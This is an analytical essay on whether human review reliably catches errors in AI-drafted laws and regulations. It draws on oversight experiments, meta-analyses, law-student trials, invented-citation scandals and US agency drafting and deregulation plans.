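Sampling also works only for outputs that an institution knows about. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that "most staff" use AI, after one of her amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the phrase "Claude responded" still in it. An office can't randomly sample work that staff do in private chatbot accounts.

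### Software that flags old regulations

US agencies have also used software to search existing regulations for faults. In a 2019 pilot, the Department of Health and Human Services applied RegExplorer, a tool made by Deloitte, to its own rules. *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (Sharkey, 2023) describes how the software highlighted "candidate" provisions that might be outdated, to support reviews by the department's subject experts. In November 2020 the department issued a rule that corrected nearly 100 citations and removed misspellings and other erroneous text. It described these changes as administrative and non-substantive, and said they were only a portion of the pilot's results.

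The number of corrections shows that the software was useful, but measuring its accuracy would also require knowing how many flags the experts rejected and how many faults the software missed.

In a three-month pilot at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main US public health insurance programmes, contractors translated a small set of rules on subsidies for portable oxygen equipment into a formal model that a computer could reason about. Officials already knew that some of these rules defined eligible devices inconsistently, and they wanted to see whether the software would find the inconsistencies. It did, and the agency considered the pilot a success. Like Ilves's test of chatbots on the Estonian gambling law, the pilot shows only that the method can find a known fault, not how it would perform across thousands of unexamined rules.

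Some tools only measure features that may indicate a problem. The Department of Transportation built a dashboard that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in its regulations and records sentence length and the date of the last update. Sharkey notes the criticism that RegData, the method behind the dashboard, ignores wording that relieves people of obligations. An exemption for small casinos, for example, makes a regulation longer and may add a "must" although it reduces the burden, so a high count is a reason to read a regulation but not to repeal it.

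Repealing a rule changes the law just as writing one does, so a lawyer should read every provision the agency proposes to cut or amend. Sampling is useful for provisions the software did not flag. If a tool flags 300 of 10,000 provisions, experts can read all 300, but they also need to check a random sample of the other 9,700. Even if they check 300 of those and find no faults, up to about 1 per cent of the 9,700, or 97 provisions, could still be faulty.

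## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The safety argument's fourth premise is that reviewers notice errors and do not defer to the AI. An expert who finds no faults in 300 provisions may have overlooked several. No published controlled study appears to have tested the premise with legislative drafters. Experiments with other professionals and with law students support it only in part. People usually do better with AI than alone, but they miss some errors, and bad suggestions can influence them even after a warning.

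### The missing test with drafters

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would give drafters AI-written clauses containing known errors and measure the share they caught. To measure automation bias, the researchers would tell half the drafters that a colleague had written the clauses. People also miss mistakes in each other's work, so only the difference in catch rates between the two groups would show deference to the AI.

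The nearest studies do not measure whether reviewers catch AI errors. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick tested what ChatGPT and Grok could do by having them analyse the FoRGED Act, a US bill to reform military procurement, and suggest improvements. New Zealand's trial of explanatory notes aimed to find out whether a model could produce a workable first draft, according to Apolitical. In the US House drafting office, a group of staff is evaluating Microsoft Copilot to make work such as legal research more efficient, according to The Next Web. With little extra work, that group could include some clauses with planted errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

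Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from other kinds of work. Drafters look for loopholes as part of their job and often know the surrounding statutes, which should help them catch more errors. But in many experiments, people choose between two options with all the facts in front of them, while a drafter has to notice that a limit is missing or a definition has lapsed. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes reviewers make than to how often drafters would make them.

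### Professionals who could overrule the system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals overseeing AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done well in an earlier task, which involved adding up numbers for job applicants and repaying money for loan applicants.

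The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the participants who saw its recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and Italians also did worse. The warning evidently didn't stop the bad advice from influencing participants, who were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

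However, even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In its summary, published by EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

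The experiment suggests that a review should not be judged by how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. Participants rejected a lot of good advice, and their decisions still showed some of the generic AI's bias. If a drafting office reported that its lawyers had rewritten 45 per cent of the AI's clauses, this would be reassuring only if those clauses were the faulty ones.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, which tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts in public-sector decisions. In two studies in the Netherlands, with 605 and 904 participants, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second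 study, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no effect of the stereotype either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials more alert. If they are right, awareness of a specific danger can help, although nobody knows how long that alertness lasts.

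An error that a reviewer misses stays in the bill, whether the reviewer trusted the clause because a machine wrote it or because it looked like a competent colleague's work. The second reason may be the more serious risk for experienced counsel. For example, a clause on promotional credit that follows the usual practice of earlier tax acts would match their expectations and give them no reason to be suspicious.

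Other experiments are more discouraging. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify incorrect recommendations and improve on them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. But the same article reports that child welfare experts have corrected wrong algorithmic advice and that ChatGPT's users have easily spotted many of its factual errors.

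A more accurate system may also make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI system improves. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs using AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. A drafter who has found nothing to correct in 50 explanatory notes will probably read the next one less closely too.

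### People and AI together, compared with either alone

A single experiment's result may depend on an unusual task, so it helps to pool results from many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them involved older kinds of AI, and a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on combining humans with generative AI.

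Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations:

*g* ≈ (average with human and AI together − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The *g* value includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. A *g* of 0.5 is conventionally a medium-sized improvement, and a negative *g* means the combination did worse.

| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
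|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The human or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The comparison with humans working alone is closer to the standard for safe drafting, which is that AI-assisted laws should contain no more errors after review than laws people write unaided. On average, the results are encouraging. But they combine many measures of performance, including speed and creative quality, and the average score can rise even if the rare errors that do serious damage in a statute become more common.

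The comparison with the better performer is more relevant to whether reviewers catch the AI's errors without rejecting its good answers. If they did both reliably, the combination would do better than either people or the AI alone. On average, it did worse than the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis allow this comparison, so its result is less certain than that of the other comparison.

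Two tasks from one study in the 2024 analysis show how much the result depends on the reviewer's own ability. People asked to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, *g* for the combination relative to the better performer was 0.46 when the human was stronger alone and −0.54 when the AI was.

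This is good news for drafting as long as expert drafters are still better than language models, as Bar-Siman-Tov judged they were in 2025. It would be less reassuring if a ministry official with no legal training were reviewing the AI draft. Even expert drafters may not remain better at every part of the job as models improve. Software can already find every undefined term in a long bill more reliably than a tired reader, and a drafter who overrules it may introduce an error.

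The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That supports giving reference checks to software and policy questions to officials. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

The later analysis itself relied on people checking AI output, the problem it studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even if a sample of 30 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 10 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were small, and an AI system from another model family checked a further sample. The broad pattern is still fairly credible because it matches the 2024 analysis, which drew on an almost entirely different set of studies.

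### Lawyers who work with AI text

Trials with law students come closest to the work of drafters. The earliest, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and colleagues tested two newer tools, Vincent AI and o1-preview. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives details from an earlier version of the paper. The 127 students each completed six assignments. On four of these, the quality of the work was 8 to 15 per cent higher with Vincent AI than without AI, and about 10 to 28 per cent higher with o1-preview.

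The tools mainly improved the work's clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single document they had been given. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only assignment that involved drafting binding terms. This assignment is the closest to legislative drafting, though a contract between two parties is usually much simpler than a statute.

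Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with 3 for Vincent AI. If the students divided their assignments evenly between the three conditions, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work (127 × 6 / 3), so at most about 4 per cent of the o1-preview work contained a hallucination. That rate is low, but all 11 hallucinations remained after a student's review. The share of hallucinations that the students caught is unknown, because nobody reported how many they had noticed and removed.

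In a later trial, described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. Students who used AI for the summary did that task 50 to 70 per cent better. They also did better on the analysis that followed, which all the students wrote without AI. This counts against the fear that a little help from AI immediately weakens a lawyer's own reasoning.

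In the final stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. According to the university's account, AI may have replaced careful thinking in these cases. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, adds that fatigue and time pressure may have contributed.

Luck could also explain the changes, because a memo's score partly depends on it. The highest-scoring memos would tend to score lower the next time even if nobody had changed them, and the lowest-scoring memos would tend to score higher. A comparison group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to luck, but this stage had none. The result is a reason to be cautious about letting a model rewrite a good draft, but it doesn't prove that doing so is harmful.

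All of these participants were students, who are less able than experienced counsel to recognise a subtle legal error. They also knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more careful than people doing routine work. It is therefore unclear whether experienced counsel doing routine reviews would catch more or fewer errors than these students did.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

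Reviewers can also adopt a system's views without noticing. Anchoring, the influence of a first draft on later judgement, is especially hard to detect when the reviewer ends up agreeing with the draft.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested a related effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) by asking 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, some had a writing assistant that suggested favourable text, and some had one that suggested critical text. The assistants influenced both the posts and the opinions people reported in a survey afterwards, so people had done more than accept convenient sentences.

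In experiments with more than 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did little to reduce the effect. Much like the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, it gave them reason to be suspicious but no way to work out what they would otherwise have thought.

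These participants were members of the public writing short texts with little at stake. Legislative counsel work from an instruction, and their own opinion of casinos shouldn't affect the bill, so the effect is more worrying for the officials and legislators who decide the policy, particularly on points the instruction doesn't cover. Ramiro Rosário, the Porto Alegre councillor, accepted ChatGPT's idea of free water for victims of theft without an earlier view of his own to compare it with.

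### Invented references in official documents

Two official reports from 2025 show that institutions can miss even errors that are easy to check.

The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte, a consulting firm, about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book its supposed author had never written. The report also cited other works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

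In Norway, the municipality of Tromsø used a report to support plans for reorganising its schools. Journalists at the local newspaper iTromsø looked for the research the report cited and found that 11 of its 18 sources apparently did not exist. The municipality's chief executive acknowledged that staff had used AI and that quality control had fallen short.

The Australian report had passed through a large professional firm and the government department that commissioned it. The Norwegian report had passed through the municipality's administration, which was ready to base a decision on it. Nobody at these institutions can have looked up every reference, because a library search would have revealed the problem. An outsider did this check in both cases.

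These cases are better evidence of what institutions do than of what reviewers can do. A person who opens every reference will catch nearly all the invented ones. Errors that are harder to catch, such as a real source that doesn't support the claim, may be more common in documents that nobody has exposed. Two scandals also can't show how often errors get through, since reports with sound references don't make the news.

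Courts have seen many more examples. According to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, the researcher Damien Charlotin has documented around 1,400 cases worldwide in which AI errors reached a court filing, more than 955 of them in the United States. LexBlog compares the American figure with about 40 million cases since January 2023, or one documented error per 41,000 cases.

That ratio does not measure how well lawyers review AI text, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and Charlotin can only count the errors that someone caught. In litigation, the opposing lawyer also has a strong reason to look up every citation, a safeguard that most policy reports lack. An opposition party could do the same for a government bill, but only if it has the staff and access to the sources.

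### Green's argument and the reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, draws on 41 policies to argue that requiring human review might do harm if people are unreliable reviewers. He cites evidence that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He then argues that requiring oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise have had to fix or do without. He adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the result.

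Green instead wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The evidence for the first half of his argument is fairly strong, though much of it concerns predictions and scores, not text. The second half is harder to test because it depends on what a government would have done without the promise of human review. The second half partly fits Alberta, where the minister relied on counsel's review before anyone knew how well that review would work. But the government also disclosed its plan and chose a low-risk subject.

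The main reply to Green is that poor oversight results from poor training and design, which institutions can improve. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service rejected more than 97 per cent of the AI summaries in its trial, so experts can be strict when their task is to grade a system. Staying this strict in routine work is harder, and researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers do so, with mixed results.

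**Explanations.** A system can give reasons for its suggestion to help the reviewer judge it. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation, but this is another exploratory finding, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, had affected an applicant's grade, and the generic AI still influenced them. An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it against something else. For example, a reviewer can verify "this definition comes from section 31" in a minute, but mostly has to take "this is standard practice in tax law" on trust.

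In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide first, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. However, people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the size of the effect may not carry over to law.

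Reviewers may need to do more than state their general views beforehand. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment listed their preferences before they saw any applicants, but they didn't judge each pair before seeing the AI's grades. For the casino clause, a drafter could write down who gets the relief, how to calculate it and where it ends before opening the AI's version. The drafter could then compare "half the gift off the tax bill" with the AI's "deduct from taxable revenue".

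**Seeded errors.** An institution can plant known errors to keep reviewers alert and measure what share they catch. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Better AI could likewise lead reviewers to miss a larger share of real errors, because it makes them rarer.

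Searching a picture differs from reading a statute, and no published study appears to have tested whether people who review legislation catch planted errors. A drafting office could still run such a test cheaply. It should use copies of old bills rather than pending ones, since a planted error that everyone missed might become law.

**Training and feedback.** The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Both requests are reasonable, but the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine suggests that practice and an explanation of the algorithm are not enough. Training on the office's own past errors may work better than a general course on AI, though this is a guess until someone compares the two.

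The reply is therefore partly right. Some designs do reduce overreliance, and Green's argument doesn't show that human review is useless. But an office can't assume that its arrangement works just because a different one helped people choose ingredients. Walter argues that institutions should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that the overseers prevent harm in the case at hand, which is close to Green's demand for evidence.

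### How many errors remain

A measured catch rate would let an office estimate the residual errors in its drafts. If a draft contains *N* errors and a reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the number left is

*N* × (1 − *c*)

A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of ten errors leaves two. If a second reviewer also catches 80 per cent, independently of the first, 0.4 errors remain on average (10 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, two still remain. Real reviewers usually fall between these cases. For example, if the second catches half of what the first missed, one error remains.

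The same calculation shows how a better first draft can lead to a worse law. Suppose a draft that people wrote unaided has six errors and the reviewer catches 80 per cent, leaving 1.2. An AI draft of the same bill has four errors, so the reviewer must catch at least 70 per cent of them to do as well (4 × 0.3 = 1.2). If the reviewer trusts the AI and catches only 60 per cent, 1.6 errors remain. These numbers are invented, and they treat all errors as equally serious, although one mistaken tax deduction can do more harm than a dozen broken references.

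An office can also estimate how many errors both reviewers have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If that is also the second reviewer's catch rate for the whole draft, then 10 is two-thirds of the total:

total errors ≈ 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one is left. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

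This estimate is too low if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, because errors that neither is likely to notice hardly affect the calculation. The office can reduce this problem by having one reviewer work from the ministry's instruction and the other from the statute book. Neither should see the other's corrections until both have finished.

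## Whether review fits the available time and staff

Having two lawyers read every draft independently reveals more errors but doubles the review time. The safety argument's fifth premise is that reviewers have the time and the skill, but offices often turn to AI mainly because they are short of time. The premise probably holds for short texts that closely follow an existing model. It is doubtful where drafts arrive faster than experienced lawyers can check them, and two US plans for rapid rule-making appear to leave too little time for a proper check.

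### When AI drafting saves work

AI drafting saves work only if

*G* + *V* + *R* < *W*

where *G* is the time it takes to generate the draft, including preparing the request, *V* the time to review it, *R* the time to repair it, and *W* the time to write and check the same text without AI. The formula has to count the hours of everyone involved.

The tax authority's regulation on filing dates for the casino tax is a case where AI might help. Suppose the authority already has a good regulation on filing dates for betting duty. An official would need eight hours to adapt and check it by hand. With AI, the official spends half an hour preparing the request, three hours comparing the result with the old regulation, and one hour on repairs. The total is 4.5 hours, a saving of 3.5. (A good template might save nearly as much.)

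The relief for gifts to treatment charities is harder. Suppose that without AI, counsel would need nine hours to read the related acts and settle questions with the ministry, and three hours to write and check the clause, for a total of 12. An AI draft takes half an hour to generate, but counsel still need the nine hours to be able to tell that it contains a deduction where the ministry wanted a credit. They then spend 1.5 hours checking the clause and two hours repairing it. The total is 13 hours, one more than without AI.

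Even a perfect draft would have saved only one hour here, because counsel would still have had to do everything except the repairs to confirm it was perfect. In general, if drafting and review both require *U* hours to understand the law and the policy, AI can save at most *W* − *U* hours, which is a quarter of the work in this example. A model can reduce *U* by finding related provisions, but someone has to check that they are the right ones.

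The condition is stricter when many drafts are unusable. If a share *q* of drafts are usable as written and staff write the rest from scratch, AI saves time only if *G* + *V* < *q* × *W*. In the Congressional Research Service trial, *q* was below 0.03. At that rate, if an analyst needs two hours to write a summary, generating and checking one with AI would have to take less than 3.6 minutes. Repairing a failed summary may be quicker than starting again, so the real limit could be looser. Consult's 22 hours of checking met the condition much more easily because officials needed to check only a sample.

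The person who decides to use AI may not be the one who does the extra work it creates. For example, a congressional staffer might spend ten minutes on an AI draft instead of two hours on careful instructions, and the lawyers who receive the draft might then need three hours more than usual. Congress as a whole would lose more than an hour, even though the staffer saved nearly two.

### The House Office of the Legislative Counsel

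This office's lawyers draft bills and amendments for members and committees of the US House of Representatives. In 2026 Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. The Next Web relays the claim that repairing AI-drafted bills takes longer than drafting them from scratch, but that claim comes from one unnamed person who has advised the office on technology. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting also told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House.

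The office's own figures measure its workload, but not how much of it comes from AI. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* reports that requests rose by 72 per cent in the first 60 days of the current Congress, which began in January 2025. When Burke, who heads the office, testified again in March 2026, he gave a much smaller increase of 5.7 per cent for the first 13 months.

| Requests to the office | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
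|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Following 11 months or so | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If both testimonies count requests in the same way, the office received slightly fewer requests than before after the early rush. The 72 per cent figure, which Politico cited, is therefore a poor guide to the whole year.

The office has also grown. It had 68 lawyers in the second session of the previous Congress and 78 in the first session of the current one. Using those numbers, requests per lawyer over 13 months fell from about 323 to 298. But the number of requests is a crude measure of work. If more requests now arrive with a long AI-written text attached, each could take more time, and total hours could rise even though requests per lawyer fell.

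Much of the longer-term increase came before language models were in common use. House members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, which ended weeks after ChatGPT's release. They introduced 10,564 in the next Congress.

The claim about repair time is still plausible. Burke told Congress in March that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He was referring to text written by people as well as computers, so the problem is partly that counsel receive a finished text without the discussion that should have come first. Many AI drafts probably take the office more time than they save. How many do, and how much time they add, is unknown, and lawyers may remember the worst drafts best. The office could find out by recording the hours spent on a few hundred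 similar requests, some with a supplied draft and some with only a description of the policy.

Burke describes a new "formatting only" track that the office introduced in response to its workload. Staff who already have a text can ask the office to format it without legal review, which lets its lawyers concentrate on clients who want their advice. This was a sensible way to save time when people wrote most of the texts, but it weakens the safety argument because an AI-drafted bill could take the same route. The bill would come back in the proper form although no lawyer in the office had checked what it did. Committees could still find the errors later, but they would be wrong to assume that the office had already looked for them.

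Members and lobbyists can also use tools that the office reportedly can't. Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus, who helped design the House's Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that legislative counsel cannot use commercially available AI, and called this "a complete incongruency". The restriction may not be absolute, since a group in the office is evaluating Microsoft Copilot. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House planned to offer up to 6,000 Copilot licences for a year to a limited number of staff in each office.

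The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, has developed its own AI drafting tool, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The "Byrd Bot" generates provisions meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires provisions in certain budget bills to have a budgetary effect. The group used the tool for a plan containing $1.6 trillion of spending and tax cuts.

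Better tools for counsel would reduce *V*, at least for checking references and definitions, and a trial that recorded review times would show by how much.

### A draft regulation in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation has a more ambitious plan, to use its version of Google's Gemini to draft safety regulations. ProPublica revealed it in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. Supporters of the plan mainly want speed. Complex regulations can take months or years, and the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. He said Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. At a December 2025 demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest. One employee remembered the presenter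 saying that much of the explanatory text in a regulation was "word salad" anyway.

There is a reasonable case for speed, because a delayed safety rule leaves people exposed to the danger it is meant to reduce. An adequate rule this year may be better than an excellent one in three years. The 30-day draft would also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important regulations, and normally to public comment before becoming final. Bridget Dooling, a law professor and former official of that office, told ProPublica that it makes sense to try these tools, though with a lot of scepticism.

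But a 20-minute draft reduces only *G*. For the department to save 80 to 90 per cent of the work, understanding, checking and repairing the draft would together have to take no more than a fifth of the original time. Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that final rules are often hundreds of pages long, and argues that reviewing them properly could require about as much human judgement as ordinary rule-making. Reading 300 pages at two minutes a page takes ten hours, 30 times as long as generating them, and that doesn't include checking any sources.

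The demonstration was a poor test of how much time Gemini would save. Gemini received a few keywords and produced something that looked like a proposed regulation, but one employee said it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. If the employee was right, someone would still have had to write that text.

The department also has fewer people to check the output. It has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Review may still be possible with 7 per cent fewer staff, but losing a few specialists could matter a great deal if, for example, only a handful of people know why a pipeline regulation requires a particular valve.

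Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a "high school intern" write regulations and warned that people would get hurt. He left in August 2025, before the plan was in the works by his account, so his view is an expert's judgement of the idea rather than its results. Zerzan gave critics a stronger reason for concern when, according to meeting notes, he told colleagues, "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." If managers mainly reward the number of rules produced, they will see a reviewer who spends an extra week on one rule as an obstacle.

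The department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. It is unclear what became of that rule, or whether the department has completed any draft within 30 days. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two of the administration's technology officials doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

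### The proposal to remove half of federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, proposed using an AI tool to find federal regulations that the government could repeal. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 claimed that 100,000 of more than 200,000 regulations "can be deleted". Agencies would use the tool to make their own lists by 1 September, and DOGE thought they could do this in under four weeks.

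Supporters see old regulations as a large cost that nobody has had time to reduce. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* states that reviewing 100,000 regulations would ordinarily take 3.6 million hours, and that the AI tool would save 93 per cent of that labour. The aim was to alter or eliminate about half of all federal rules by January 2026.

These figures imply 36 hours of work per regulation without the tool and about 2.5 hours with it. At 40 hours a week for 20 weeks, the full 3.6 million hours would require 4,500 people, and the reduced total would require 315. By the supporters' own numbers, the government could have found enough staff, but the plan works only if 2.5 hours per regulation is enough time to catch the tool's mistakes.

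HUD (2026), the federal housing department, told its staff in slides that "all you do is review the spreadsheet" and then edit or comment on its recommendations. It promised that the software would complete the research on what statutes require for each section, and that staff would be "in full control" of which regulations stayed. Staff could reject any recommendation, but to know which ones to reject, they would have to repeat some of the research that the software was supposed to save them.

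Suppose a lawyer gets 30 minutes of the 2.5 hours, and the tool recommends repealing a regulation that sets casino tax filing dates because the casino tax act doesn't require it. In that time, the lawyer can read the regulation and the act and confirm that the act doesn't require filing dates. But another act may oblige the authority to set filing dates for every tax. The recommendation is sound only if no statute requires the regulation, and half an hour is very little time to check that. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool misunderstood complex legal language, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations".

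A small error rate would matter at this scale. If the tool were wrong about 5 per cent of 100,000 regulations and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the mistakes, the government would still wrongly repeal 1,000 regulations. A shorter review would presumably catch fewer mistakes.

The timetable also left little room for the legal process. Because a repeal generally needs a new regulation, it typically takes about a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*. Repeals from lists completed in September 2025 would therefore have taken effect around September 2026, eight months after the target. Dan Berkowitz, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, added that the government needed people who understood AI but was going through an "exodus" of staff. (Critics also raise legal objections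 to machine-written reasons, which are a separate problem from the lack of time.)

The administration responded partly by shortening the process. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025) lists an October 2025 memo that reduced the time for White House review of deregulatory actions and repeated an earlier call to skip public comment in some cases. These steps would make the timetable more realistic, but they would also leave less time and fewer outside readers for a process that already relied on hurried review inside the agencies.

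In late 2025, the same list described the results of the DOGE effort as "far from clear", and they remain unclear now that the deadline has passed. The idea continued beyond the original presentation in a related tool that also looks for sections no statute requires. It is called SweetREX, after its developer, an undergraduate on leave from the University of Chicago. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes newly released documents in which officials planned to use the tool for "regulation extermination" and even to write new statutes. The documents are good evidence of how officials promoted the tool, but they don't show how many rules were repealed.

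Ohio's figure is more modest. Senator Jon Husted, who led the state's project as lieutenant governor, estimates that using AI to help experts streamline the state code saves 58,000 hours over a decade. That is 5,800 hours a year, or roughly the work of three full-time employees. The estimate comes from the project's leading advocate, but it is at least believable.

### If junior lawyers no longer draft

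Today's reviewers learned to recognise a bad clause largely by writing clauses and having a senior colleague correct them. If AI writes the first drafts, junior lawyers may get less of this practice, and in ten or twenty years fewer people may be able to check the AI's work. The effect would be slow, so an office might not notice it until its senior lawyers had retired.

The House office already has difficulty training people quickly enough. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", because the lawyers with expertise in a subject must both draft on it and teach newcomers. Between 2018 and April 2025, the number of lawyers rose from 47 to 73, while their average experience fell from 15.5 to 12.1 years, mostly because of hiring. The number with less than ten years of service rose from about 19 to 41, while the number with at least 30 years fell from about nine (19 per cent) to seven (9 per cent).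 A few senior lawyers therefore have many more juniors to train, and repairing AI drafts leaves them less time to teach. In 2025 the office tried to ease the problem by including four of its former lawyers among 11 recruits, since they needed no training and could teach the others.

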